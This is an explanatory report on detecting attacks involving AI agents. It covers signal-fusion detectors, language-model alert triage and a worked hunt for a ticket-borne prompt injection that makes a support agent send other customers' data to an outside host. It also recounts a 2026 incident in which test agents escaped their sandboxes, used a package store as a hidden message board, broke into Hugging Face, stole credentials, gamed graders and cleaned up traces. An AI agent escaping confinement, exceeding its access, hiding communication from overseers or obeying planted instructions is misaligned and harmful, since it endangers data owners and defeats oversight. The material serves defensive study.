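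Agents change in similar ways when developers give them new tools. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. None did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, although one design reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. When fewer than about 50% of tool calls involved a tool seen in training, the ranking of the detectors reversed, so the best detector on the standard test would have been the wrong choice for an agent with mostly new tools. Hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this for some detectors by teaching them to cope with unknown names.

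AlignmentCheck, an untrained monitor, transferred better. It prompts a general-purpose language model to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves a goal the user did not set, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. But with an openly available language model and the monitor's standard decision rule, fewer than 10% of its alerts would flag real attacks at an attack rate of 2%.

### Fewer sessions or more evidence

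A team can cut false alarms by scoring only the sessions in which an attack could do serious harm. Suppose that 200 of the company's 10,000 daily sessions both read sensitive data and send something outside the company. If the graph network scored only those 200, it would raise about 21 false alarms a day instead of 1,070. The team would need a separate detector to catch attacks that take other forms, such as deleting records.

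Another way is to raise an alarm only when several detectors flag the same session. If three detectors had the graph network's error rates and made their mistakes independently, this rule would produce only about 12 false alarms a day, but it would catch only 45% of the attacks. Real detectors are also rarely independent, because a legitimate but unusual task is likely to trigger all three.

Signal fusion is less strict. It adds up the evidence about each identity over several hours, so no single signal has to be conclusive and the detectors don't all have to agree. This is useful for detecting attackers who use a stolen account, because they may do several slightly unusual things, each easy to explain on its own.

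### A test with ten false alarms a day

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested signal fusion on a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees, 343 devices and 23 services, and its 35 log sources produce 415,040 events a day. The simulation includes 26 types of attack, among them stolen accounts, misuse of emergency access and theft of model weights. It also includes harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to an outage. None of the attacks targets an AI agent, but fusion only needs signals attached to identities, so a team could apply it to agents that have their own identities.

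Each method first learned from 12 hours of activity. Canale then sorted each method's alerts by score and counted the attacks the method found before false positives exceeded ten a day. The table gives averages over ten simulated runs.

| Method | False positives a day at its own threshold | Recall at that threshold | Recall within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns in single events | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
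| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Tuned rules | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Fusion for each identity, with tuned rules | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Fusion across linked identities, with tuned rules | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Fixed patterns had the highest recall at their own threshold but were useless within the budget. The baselines flagged new pairs and unusual volumes, much as an agent baseline would. They found more than half the attacks, but their false alarms scored too high for analysts to reach most of the real ones. The tuned rules did far better because the system had learned exceptions, as an experienced security team would. If a rule kept firing on a service's harmless activity during the first 12 hours, the system ignored that rule for that service.

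Canale could set the threshold at exactly ten false positives a day only because every event in the simulation is labelled. A real team has to choose its threshold in advance. When Canale fixed the thresholds on three runs and applied them to the other seven, recall for both tuned fusion methods changed by no more than a percentage point, but false positives exceeded ten a day in two to four of the seven runs. A team with a strict limit on false positives should therefore set its threshold a little higher than past data suggest.

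The limit on daily false positives also becomes harder to meet as a company grows. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, recall within ten false positives a day fell from 62% to 32% for a method that combined fusion with direct alerts for severe signals. The computation per event hardly changed, so more computers would not solve the problem, though a larger company could employ more analysts to review alerts.

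### How two weak signals become one alert

Fusion starts by giving each signal a weight that depends on how rare it is:

weight = score ÷ (1 + firings a day ÷ 10)

It then updates the risk of the identity concerned:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

Suppose an employee's account logs in from a laptop it has never used. This signal has a score of 0.6 and its rule fires twice a day, so its weight is 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. A few minutes later, the account reads a dataset for the first time. That signal has a score of 0.75 and its rule fires five times a day, so its weight is 0.75 ÷ 1.5 = 0.5. The account's risk rises from 0 to 0.5 after the first signal and to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 after the second. Canale's system raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7, provided that two different signals contributed or one had a weight of at least 0.5. The two signals therefore raise an alert together,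 although neither would have done so alone.

If the dataset rule fired 50 times a day, the second weight would be 0.125 and the risk would reach only 0.56. With untuned rules, fusion using the formula above produced 30 false positives a day, while a version that discounted very common signals much less produced 290. Both had an overall recall of 62%.

Each signal's risk score also halves every six hours. If the account had read the dataset six hours after the login, the first signal would have fallen to 0.25 and the total would have reached 0.625, too low for an alert. A longer half-life would preserve more of the first signal, but when Canale extended it from one hour to 24, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. Combining signals this way is therefore poorly suited to detecting slow theft, which requires a separate baseline over a longer period.

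An account with a risk figure of 0.75 deserves attention before one at 0.5, but that doesn't mean it has a 75% chance of being under attack. The formula would give a probability if each weight were the chance that its signal meant an attack and the signals were independent, but the weights are only estimates of how suspicious each signal is.

### Following an attack across identities

An attack often involves several identities. An intruder may take over an employee's account, use it to start a job under a service account and then read data from that job. If the system scores each identity's risk separately, every score may stay below 0.7.

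Canale's graph method links identities and other things that appear in the same events, such as a person and the job they started. When an identity produces a signal, each of its neighbours receives a signal with 40% of that weight. Suppose an employee's risk is already 0.65 when a linked service account does something unusual with a weight of 0.5. The employee receives a signal of 0.2, which raises their risk to 1 − 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.72 and triggers an alert. Anything with more than 150 neighbours passes on no risk, because one odd event at a popular dataset would otherwise make everyone who used it look suspicious.

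To measure the value of the links, Canale removed them and kept everything else the same. Recall within the budget fell from 81% to 62% for the 121 attacks that left traces in more than one layer of the company's systems, such as its administration tools and its running programs. It fell only from 66% to 63% for the 238 attacks that stayed within one layer.

The links also create more work for analysts, because one attack now raises alerts on several identities. Analysts had to open 4.3 case files for each attack detected, compared with 2.2 without the links.

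Fusion depends on accurate ownership records. When Canale withheld the list of devices and their owners, false positives rose by 64%, because an employee and their laptop became separate identities that could each trigger alerts. A company whose agents share service accounts would have a similar problem.

### The thefts that fusion missed

Fusion can only combine signals that some detector has produced. In Canale's first tests, every method that could work within the budget missed three kinds of large-scale copying: reading whole tables from one kind of database, scanning an entire table in another, and copying unusual amounts of data between sites. Each appeared as a high volume in a single log, but no baseline covered those volumes.

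Canale then added a baseline for how many rows each principal read from each table at each hour of the day, and a similar baseline for traffic between sites. With these, fusion across linked identities found 29 of the 39 thefts and raised no extra false alarms.

The hour mattered because backups sent about 30 times as much traffic between sites at night as in the daytime. A simpler baseline that ignored the hour found only 24 of the thefts and missed 12 of the 14 that involved traffic between sites. All ten of its false alarms came from backups. Including backups made its range of normal traffic so wide that most of the thefts fell within it.

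Canale designed these baselines after seeing which thefts had escaped, so the result of 29 of 39 shows that the gap can be closed but doesn't show that the same baselines would find an unfamiliar kind of theft. A team could look for similar gaps by listing the logs that record large reads or transfers and checking which have no volume baseline.

### Letting a language model close alerts

Language models can also decide which alerts an analyst needs to see, and Hugging Face has used them for this triage. In Canale's tests, a model received each fused alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as the employee's role and usual hours. It classified the alert as malicious, benign or in need of review, and gave a confidence score. The system closed alerts that the model classified as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7.

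The models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also closed many real alerts. Fusion had detected 39 attacks in this test, and the last column shows how many of them were left with no alert.

| Triage | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 of 39 (28%) |
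| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |

A team that measured only the remaining false positives would think the triage had worked very well. To notice that triage is also discarding real attacks, the team has to include known attacks among the alerts and count how many still reach an analyst. Attackers can also write text that misleads the model.

Canale's remedy is a fixed policy that decides, before the model answers, which alerts it may close. Rare, severe signals go straight to analysts. So does any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more, without a call to the model. The model may close a remaining alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

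In three two-day simulations, fusion across linked identities detected 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of the 127 to analysts regardless of Gemini 4's answer. The model could have removed the other 25, but it left at least one alert open for each. False positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Canale generated three more simulations after settling on the design. False positives were again 5.8 a day, but the model removed all the alerts for four attacks.

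Linking identities contributed to the improvement along with the policy. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, and those attacks still reached analysts only because the links had produced several alerts for each attack. In one simulation, the share of attacks that reached analysts rose from 37% to 67% when Canale replaced fusion for single identities with tuned fusion across linked identities, with the same model and the same number of false positives. A team whose alerts contain little evidence should probably improve the alerts before adding a model to triage them.

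The confidence rule can also fail, because the confidence score comes from the model itself. Canale trained a small triage model whose score was exactly 0.9 in every answer, because all its training examples used that number. The rule therefore never stopped the model from closing an alert. After one round of training, the model removed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on it. After a second round, it removed none but let through 10.2 false positives a day. The rule that sends high-risk alerts directly to analysts still worked, because it doesn't use the model's answer.

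### How far the results apply

These results come from one preprint, and Canale designed the simulation, the attacks and the detectors. Every system in the simulated company keeps logs, and tables connect each device, service and program to its owner. Few companies could supply records this complete for their agents.

The simulation also has far too many attacks, about 35 a day for 200 employees. Ten false positives a day are easy to tolerate when the detector also catches about 25 real attacks. At a company with one attack a month, ten false positives a day and a recall of 71% would mean about 420 false alarms for every attack found. An analyst could still examine ten alerts a day, but would need another reason to keep taking them seriously, such as regular tests with staged attacks.

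Fusion did less well on a set of simulated insider attacks made by another group. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, untuned baselines found 53% of the cases, while the two main fusion methods found 46% and 47%. Fusion raised far fewer false alarms, between 1.5 and 5.4 a day, so a team that can handle only a few a day might still prefer it.

On real logs, the methods found almost nothing within the budget. Canale used 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include red-team activity. Employees logged in to machines they had not used before so often that new-pair signals fired 32,000 times a day, and no other logs were available to corroborate them. The baselines and the standard fusion methods found none of the 169 red-team cases, even with 100 false positives a day. When Canale added a graph neural network as another source of signals, fusion raised one correct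 alert, which covered 19 of the cases. On detailed records from a single computer, fusion across linked identities found all three labelled attacks, but with 109 false positives a day.

Even in the simulation, the system missed most attacks of new types. Canale had tuned the rules when only 16 attack types existed and wrote ten more later. The complete system, including Gemini 4, detected 88% of attacks of the first 16 types and 17% of attacks of the other ten. A team can check its own detector for this weakness by having someone who didn't help tune it design the test attacks.

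## How were the AI-related intrusions of 2026 found?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The case is unusually well documented because both companies published detailed accounts of what they noticed and when.

The test was based on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had confined the agents to sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access. The agents got out by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, the store they were allowed to fetch software packages from. They then looked for the benchmark's solutions, which they guessed were on Hugging Face.

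### Four and a half days in July

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that process the datasets its users upload. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return files from its own machine, including access keys. Another malicious dataset later made workers run the agents' code.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described both techniques as ways of running code. The company's technical timeline of 27 July corrected this. The first technique only read files, according to its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. A worker can read a file without starting a new program, so hunters searching for unexpected programs would miss it.

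The agents used the stolen keys to reach other systems. According to OpenAI's incident report of 26 August, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the benchmark and an older one called CyberGym.

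Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT services company, breaks them down by day:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up a way to send commands |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading between systems |
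| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

On the Saturday, the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds. Most actions achieved nothing. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale, who writes for a security testing company, counts only 56 actions that took data out, about 0.3% of the total. Hatagale also notes that the agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half of the four and a half days.

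### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's detection system uses a language model to sort security signals from many sources. According to the July disclosure, correlating these signals revealed the intrusion. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the later timeline, which describes having to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. This resembles the signal fusion that Canale simulated, although Hugging Face hasn't published its method in comparable detail.

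The later timeline also reports a failure that the first disclosure only hinted at. The system rated the alert's severity too low and, according to Hatagale, therefore did not page the on-call staff. Hatagale's summary says the system had by then combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack, while noze's says it never did so during the intrusion. Hugging Face's first disclosure supports Hatagale's version. Either way, the records contained evidence of the attack before anyone acted on it.

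The published times show that Hugging Face took at most 58 hours to notice the intrusion and respond, though neither summary gives the exact delay. The first worker returned its files at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. Most of those 58 hours fell on a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes "any day of the week".

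Some traces were available earlier. Hatagale reports that a first attempt to make a worker fetch data from an address failed because the address was not on an approved list. Failed requests like this are common, but a dataset processor's request for the machine's own credentials is worth investigating. On 10 July, an agent also found 14 users' access keys in a public dataset and checked that they worked. If the checks came from one address, a search for addresses that used many unrelated accounts might have revealed them.

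The compromised workers left a more regular trace. According to OpenAI, a script on them fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds, or up to 17,280 times a day per worker. These workers routinely handle Hugging Face datasets, so the destination would have looked normal, but the fixed interval would have been easier to notice if the access log recorded individual reads.

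Other traces suggested that the intruder was a machine. Elastic lists several that Hugging Face's responders noticed, such as commands repeated after they had already worked, a malformed step following a skilled one, and searches for the names of benchmarks. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) adds parallel actions and made-up log entries. Elastic recommends using these signs only as supporting evidence. A company's own agents commonly leave them too, so they are more useful for understanding an intrusion than for finding one.

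The agents also avoided doing damage. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and being somewhat cautious. Hatagale says it made potentially destructive requests to the cloud service in a trial mode, which checks whether a request would be allowed without carrying it out. An alert for deleted data or stopped machines would not have fired.

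### Why hosted models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face used language models to analyze the 17,600 actions because reading them by hand was impractical. It first tried leading models through their makers' APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which included large amounts of real attack code and asked what it did. An attacker might send the same requests, and Hugging Face says the filters could not tell a responder from an attacker. A provider can't simply trust users who say they are investigating an attack, since an attacker could say so too. The first disclosure did not name the models, but according to noze, the later timeline identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

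Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. It ran a compressed version on its own hardware, so there was no provider's filter, and the attack data, including stolen credentials, stayed inside the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Much of the work was decoding the agents' data, which they had split into pieces, scrambled with a key and compressed, so a text search of the logs could not read it. But the agents had left the key in their own logs. According to noze, a simple search found only 25% of the stolen secrets that the analysts recovered once they had the key. A company that replaced only the secrets it found by searching would have left the other three quarters usable. Hugging Face also replaced credentials more widely as a precaution.

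Hugging Face was able to reconstruct as many actions as it did partly through luck. Most of the detail came from the agents' own logs, which the company retrieved from a third party's sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as a base. It then matched them against its own records from the processing machines and the API. It could not have produced the same history from its own records alone, and most victims will never obtain the attacker's logs.

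Even a good reconstruction leaves doubtful cases. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the agents scattered code from hacking exercises across the company's machines, and that the responders struggled to tell it from real malware. They rebuilt every system they were unsure about, roughly a third of the infrastructure.

The accounts also differ on whether Hugging Face's source code was changed. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code). OpenAI's later report says that an agent modified a private repository and proposed a change, but that the branch was then deleted and the change never reached the product. The later account is more specific and probably right about the modification. Both accounts could be true if the reviewers looked only at branches that still existed, which is a good reason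 to search a repository's audit log as well as its current contents.

### What OpenAI saw, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before Hugging Face was attacked. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had it to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them, turning Artifactory into a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

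On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory then caused it to fail late on 4 July. While dealing with the outage, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the system offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses. But the incident response leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

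OpenAI learned of its own role in the Hugging Face attack only after the attack had happened. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests to its cloud identity service from accounts linked to Artifactory. The requests came from later agent activity on OpenAI's systems that was not part of the Hugging Face attack. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its connection to the attack.

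The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

On 20 July, the responders searched files from an outside storage account that the agents had used and found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. During its investigation, it had also seen the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Neither company could have established the link from its own records alone.

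| Event | Began | Noticed | Who noticed | Record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange notes through Artifactory | 12 May | About 26 May | An OpenAI team | Not stated | 14 days |
| Agents take administrator control of Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI's responders | An outage alert, then Artifactory's accounts and plug-ins | 9 days |
| An intruder enters Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | Security signals from several systems | At most 58 hours |
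| The intruder turns out to be OpenAI's agents | 11 July | 20 July | Both companies | Credentials that appeared in both investigations | 9 days |
| Agents misuse identities in OpenAI's cloud | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Requests to the identity service | Same day |

None of these discoveries came from a scheduled hunt, although some of the intrusions were suited to being found by one. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Checking Artifactory's administrators against an approved list each day could have exposed such accounts without a statistical baseline, unless the agents could also have changed the list.

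Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. No independent review has settled whether OpenAI missed or failed to act on warnings. Redwood Research, which studied the agents' behaviour with the evaluation organisation METR, focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation.

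### Would today's detectors have caught it?

OpenAI now plans to monitor chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they act, wherever a model can use tools. It says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after studying what the agents did, and it gives no false-positive rate.

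An earlier page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test. On 27 June, people received an alert, identified the cause and let the test continue. OpenAI's new response rule addresses this more directly by expecting responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The rule will interrupt research whenever a false alarm takes longer than that to dismiss.

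Elastic makes a similar retrospective case for its own products. It matched each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules that it already sold, and recommends concentrating on outcomes that are hard for an attacker to avoid. Each of them has a weakness:

| Stage | What Elastic's rules look for | Why the trace could be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on a worker | A data-processing program that starts a shell or a download tool | The first technique only read files |
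| Collecting credentials | Programs that search settings and files for secrets | A worker can read its own settings without starting another program |
| Using the credentials | Bulk reads of secrets, new tokens or requests from unfamiliar addresses | Administration tools do some of the same things |
| Receiving commands | Connections to unusual destinations | The agents used popular public services, including Hugging Face's own |

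Elastic does not claim that its rules would have caught everything the agents tried. It also used public reports and mock data to replay the attack through a product that groups related alerts with language models. The replay shows how the product would present such an attack, but not whether the rules would have fired on Hugging Face's real machines or how often they would have fired on ordinary work. Hugging Face's tools did produce signals, but its system failed to rank them correctly, so additional rules might only have produced more alerts for it to misrank.

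Hatagale suggests a better test, which is to replay the published actions against a team's own detectors and record which action first raises an alert. An alert at action 4,000 leaves far more time to respond than one at action 11,000. The team would also run the detectors on an ordinary day's processing jobs to see whether the same rule fires. The result would still apply only to an attack that is already public.

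### The intrusions that nobody found

In public cases, requests to an identity service exposed agents at OpenAI, and comparing credentials linked two investigations. These cases prove that such records are useful, but they can't show what share of intrusions the records reveal, because nobody can count the intrusions that went unnoticed.

Published cases also make discovery look faster than it is, because they leave out intrusions that were never found. Suppose ten companies suffer intrusions. Four find them, after 2, 5, 9 and 12 days, and the other six never do. The average time to discovery in the published cases would be seven days, even though most of the ten intrusions would still be undiscovered after a year. The same problem affects the delays in the table above.

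The July agents were also easier to find than many intruders would be. They repeated themselves, overloaded a server and left their encryption key in a log. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to deceive the automated graders of their tasks, but saw little evidence that they had tried to hide from human reviewers. A patient intruder who did less and hid more of it would be harder to find. The intruders behind SesameOp, for example, went unnoticed for several months.

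A team can learn about intrusions it missed by searching old records with new knowledge. After the incident, OpenAI searched its models' recorded reasoning from millions of training and test sessions for behaviour like that of the July agents. It found that sharing unintended data with other agents had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model involved. OpenAI says the first known file an agent wrote to Artifactory dates from 20 April, 91 days before the company linked its agents to the attack.

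## How does a team take one hunt from hypothesis to standing detection rule?

The invented example below follows one hunt at a company whose support agent reads customers' tickets, looks up their records and replies. Many companies have similar agents. In a survey of 501 US professionals by the e-mail security vendor IRONSCALES, agents could reach ticketing and help-desk tools more often than any other system (67%).

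### The hypothesis and the query

The hunters write down this hypothesis: "Between 2 and 31 October, text in a ticket led the support agent to read other customers' records and send them outside the company." They search 30 days of activity because the company deletes message content after that.

The team needs the ticket text, the agent's traces with tool arguments and results, the customer database's access log, and the gateway and mail logs. They also check that the agent can't alter any of these. In the IRONSCALES survey, 47% of respondents said agents could access security tools and logs.

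In plain pseudocode, the query is:

```
for each session of the support agent, 2–31 October:
    skip the session unless it worked on a ticket
    if tool arguments or results are missing:
        list the session as "could not check" and skip it
    owner  = the customer who opened the ticket
    others = records the agent read that do not belong to owner
    sent   = replies, e-mails, uploads and web requests that left
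             the company after the agent first read one of others
    keep the session if sent contains a name, address, phone
             number or account number from others
```

The query searches for actions an attacker would want the agent to take. It doesn't search the tickets for suspicious instructions, because an attacker can word those in endless ways.

| Filter | Sessions left |
|---|---|
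| All sessions of the support agent | 8,600 |
| Worked on a ticket | 6,900 |
| Complete tool arguments and results | 6,555 |
| Read another customer's record | 212 |
| Sent something outside the company afterwards | 187 |
| Sent data from the other customer's record | 9 |

Most of the 212 sessions are searches by name, since a search for "M. Garcia" returns five customers. Requiring an outgoing message removes few sessions because almost every ticket ends with a reply to the customer. The last filter removes the most, 178, but it would miss data the agent had encoded or summarised. The hunters therefore also read the 20 longest outgoing messages from those 178 sessions and find nothing unusual.

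### Nine sessions to read

In six of the nine sessions, the agent answered questions from a bakery chain's head office about orders from several branches, each with its own customer number. The account manager confirms that all the numbers belong to one customer.

In two more sessions, a customer asked where a gift was, and the agent replied with the delivery address of the recipient, who also had an account. The order shows that the customer had typed in that address, so the agent revealed nothing new.

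The ninth session, on 14 October, began with a ticket about a late refund. Below the signature were instructions for the assistant to gather details of other customers awaiting refunds and submit them to a web address. The agent searched for recent refunds and opened 38 records. No other refund ticket had led to such a search. The agent then used its web tool, which normally fetches couriers' tracking pages, to send the 38 customers' names and e-mail addresses to a host that no other session that month had contacted.

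The hunters ask whether the company's red team planted the text. It did not, so they immediately pass the case to the incident response team, although they don't yet know who wrote the ticket or what happened to the data after it left.

They also search a year of network records for the same host and find one earlier connection, on 9 September. The database log shows that the agent read 12 other customers' records just before that connection. The company has already deleted that day's message content, so the team can identify the customers whose data may have been sent out but can't determine whether any was.

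### Containing the agent without losing the evidence

AWS's containment sequence saves an agent's memory before blocking its credentials. That order works if the agent has stopped acting, but if the agent may still be sending data, it's safer to revoke the credentials first, because revoking them deletes nothing. The delay at OpenAI in July, for example, gave agents time to read stored secrets.

The responders have to revoke more than one key. Temporary tokens may keep working until they expire, and helper agents may have credentials of their own. Any password or key in the records that the agent read also needs replacing. The responders then pause the agent's machine instead of deleting it, and copy the evidence:

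| Evidence | What it can show | How the team could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and pending work | Whether the agent saved the planted instruction for later sessions | A new session overwrites it |
| Versions of the prompt and model, list of tools, permissions | How the agent was set up on 14 October | A developer hurries to fix the prompt |
| Traces with arguments and results | Which text came before which action | Automatic deletion on 13 November |
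| The original ticket, with its headers and attachments | Where the ticket came from | Support staff merge or delete it |
| Database, gateway and network logs | Whether the trace is accurate | Each log has its own deletion date |

The responders suspend automatic deletion and record a hash of each copy. To study why the agent obeyed the ticket, they rebuild the agent in an isolated environment and give it the same ticket several times, because the model's response may vary. Questioning the original agent would change its memory, and its explanation might be wrong.

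The company still has about 230 tickets a day to answer. Staff can take over, or the company can run a restricted version of the agent with new credentials, no web tool and access only to the record of the customer who opened the ticket. Before restoring the full agent, the team removes the planted text from the agent's memory and from any index the agent searches.

### A rule, a logging fix and a narrower permission

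The hunters can now turn their query into a detection rule:

```
alert when the support agent, while working on a ticket,
    sends data outside the company from a customer record
unless the record belongs to the ticket's customer,
    to a linked account, or to a recipient on the same order
```

On October's records, this rule would raise one alert instead of nine. That is expected, because the hunters wrote the exceptions after seeing the false alarms. They should run the rule for a few weeks without paging anyone, to see what else it flags. An attacker could also exploit each exception. For example, someone who took over the bakery chain's e-mail account could collect every branch's records without triggering an alert.

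A second rule would raise an alert whenever the web tool contacts a host that isn't on a list of courier sites. This rule doesn't need message content and would have caught the connections in September and October. It would miss an attacker who asked for the data to be included in the reply to the ticket.

The query could not check 345 ticket sessions because the gateway had discarded every tool result above a certain size, which left its log incomplete for the sessions that read the most data. The database log shows that 31 of the 345 sessions read other customers' records. The hunters report these 31 as unchecked, and the gateway's owner raises the size limit to fix the logging.

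A narrower permission would prevent the attack as well as detect it. The lookup tool could take the customer number from the ticket system and refuse to open any other record. But the agent read other customers' records in 212 of the sessions the hunters could check, so about seven tickets a day would need a person or an approved exception. Restricting the web tool to courier sites would disrupt less work, but data could still leave in the agent's reply. The team should keep the detection rule after narrowing the permission, because an alert would then mean that the restriction had failed.

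### What if the query had found nothing?

An empty result is reassuring only if the query would probably have found the attack. Suppose the hunters started out believing there was a 10% chance the attack had happened. If the query would find 90% of such attacks, an empty result lowers that chance to 1.1%. If it would find only 30%, the chance is still 7.2%.

Missing records can hide much of an attack. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed conventional intrusions from published reports and worked out which attack actions each set of logs could prove. The full logs could prove 97.3% of the actions, records from individual machines 85.3%, and network records alone 37.3%. A team that searched only network records and found nothing would therefore have learned little about most of the attacker's possible actions. Keeping each type of log for a limited period reduced the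 share that the full logs could prove from 97.3% to 65.3%.

A team can check its logs with a staged test. It creates two fictitious customers and opens a ticket in the name of one, with instructions for the agent to look up the other and send that customer's record to a host the company owns. No real data leaves the company, and the hunters know what the logs should contain.

| Result | Conclusion |
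|---|---|
| The agent obeys and the query finds the session | The records and the query work for this version of the attack |
| The agent obeys and the query misses it | One of the logs, the links between them or the query is at fault |
| The agent ignores the ticket | The test has not checked the logs, so the team makes the same tool calls from a script under the agent's identity |

One success isn't much evidence. A query that found only 55% of such attacks would still pass five tests in a row about 5% of the time. By the same 5% standard, 20 successes out of 20 would suggest a recall of at least 86%, but only for attacks like the staged ones. The team should therefore vary the wording, the amount of data and the exfiltration route. It should also repeat the test after any change to the model, the tools or the log format, and keep the test sessions out of the agent's baseline.

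Someone outside the hunting team should know about each test, so that responders don't shut down the agent over a fictitious customer. Afterwards, the team deletes the planted tickets because an agent might later retrieve one and obey it again.

### Choosing the next hunt

To choose the next hunt, a team can score each candidate from 1 to 3 on how valuable the asset is, how easily an attacker could reach it, and how much of the attack the logs would show. Multiplying the first two scores gives a rough measure of exposure. The team can use the third to decide whether to hunt now or improve the logs first.

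| Candidate | Value | Access | Exposure | Visibility | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in documents that the staff assistant searches | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | Hunt next |
| Malicious skills loaded by coding agents | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | Start recording processes, then run a staged test |
| A stolen key for the inference API | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Hunt after that |
| Theft of the company's own small model | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Wait |

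Multiplying all three scores would push the coding agents to third place, below the stolen key, just because nobody is recording what they do. The scores are judgements, so the team should check whether changing any one by a point would change the order. If two candidates tie, the team can start with the technique that ATLAS lists as "realized", or with the one it has gone longest without hunting.

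### How ready are security teams?

Many companies would struggle to supply the records and baselines these hunts need. In a survey published in November 2026, Abnormal AI found that 46% of security professionals considered their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective. Roughly half kept baselines for agents, while 76% kept them for user log-ins.

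IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* describes the sample as 525 cybersecurity professionals from organisations with more than 1,000 employees. It also reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, though this figure probably comes from a different question.

*The Attack Surface That Grew Before Anyone Was Tracking It* advertises an Abnormal AI product that builds behavioural baselines for every user, application and agent, so the company has an interest in these results. The respondents also rated their own organisations, and their answers are hard to reconcile. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, which include agents, than from people.

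More than half of respondents said that investigating an anomaly takes at least four hours. At four hours each, ten false alarms a day would occupy five analysts full time.

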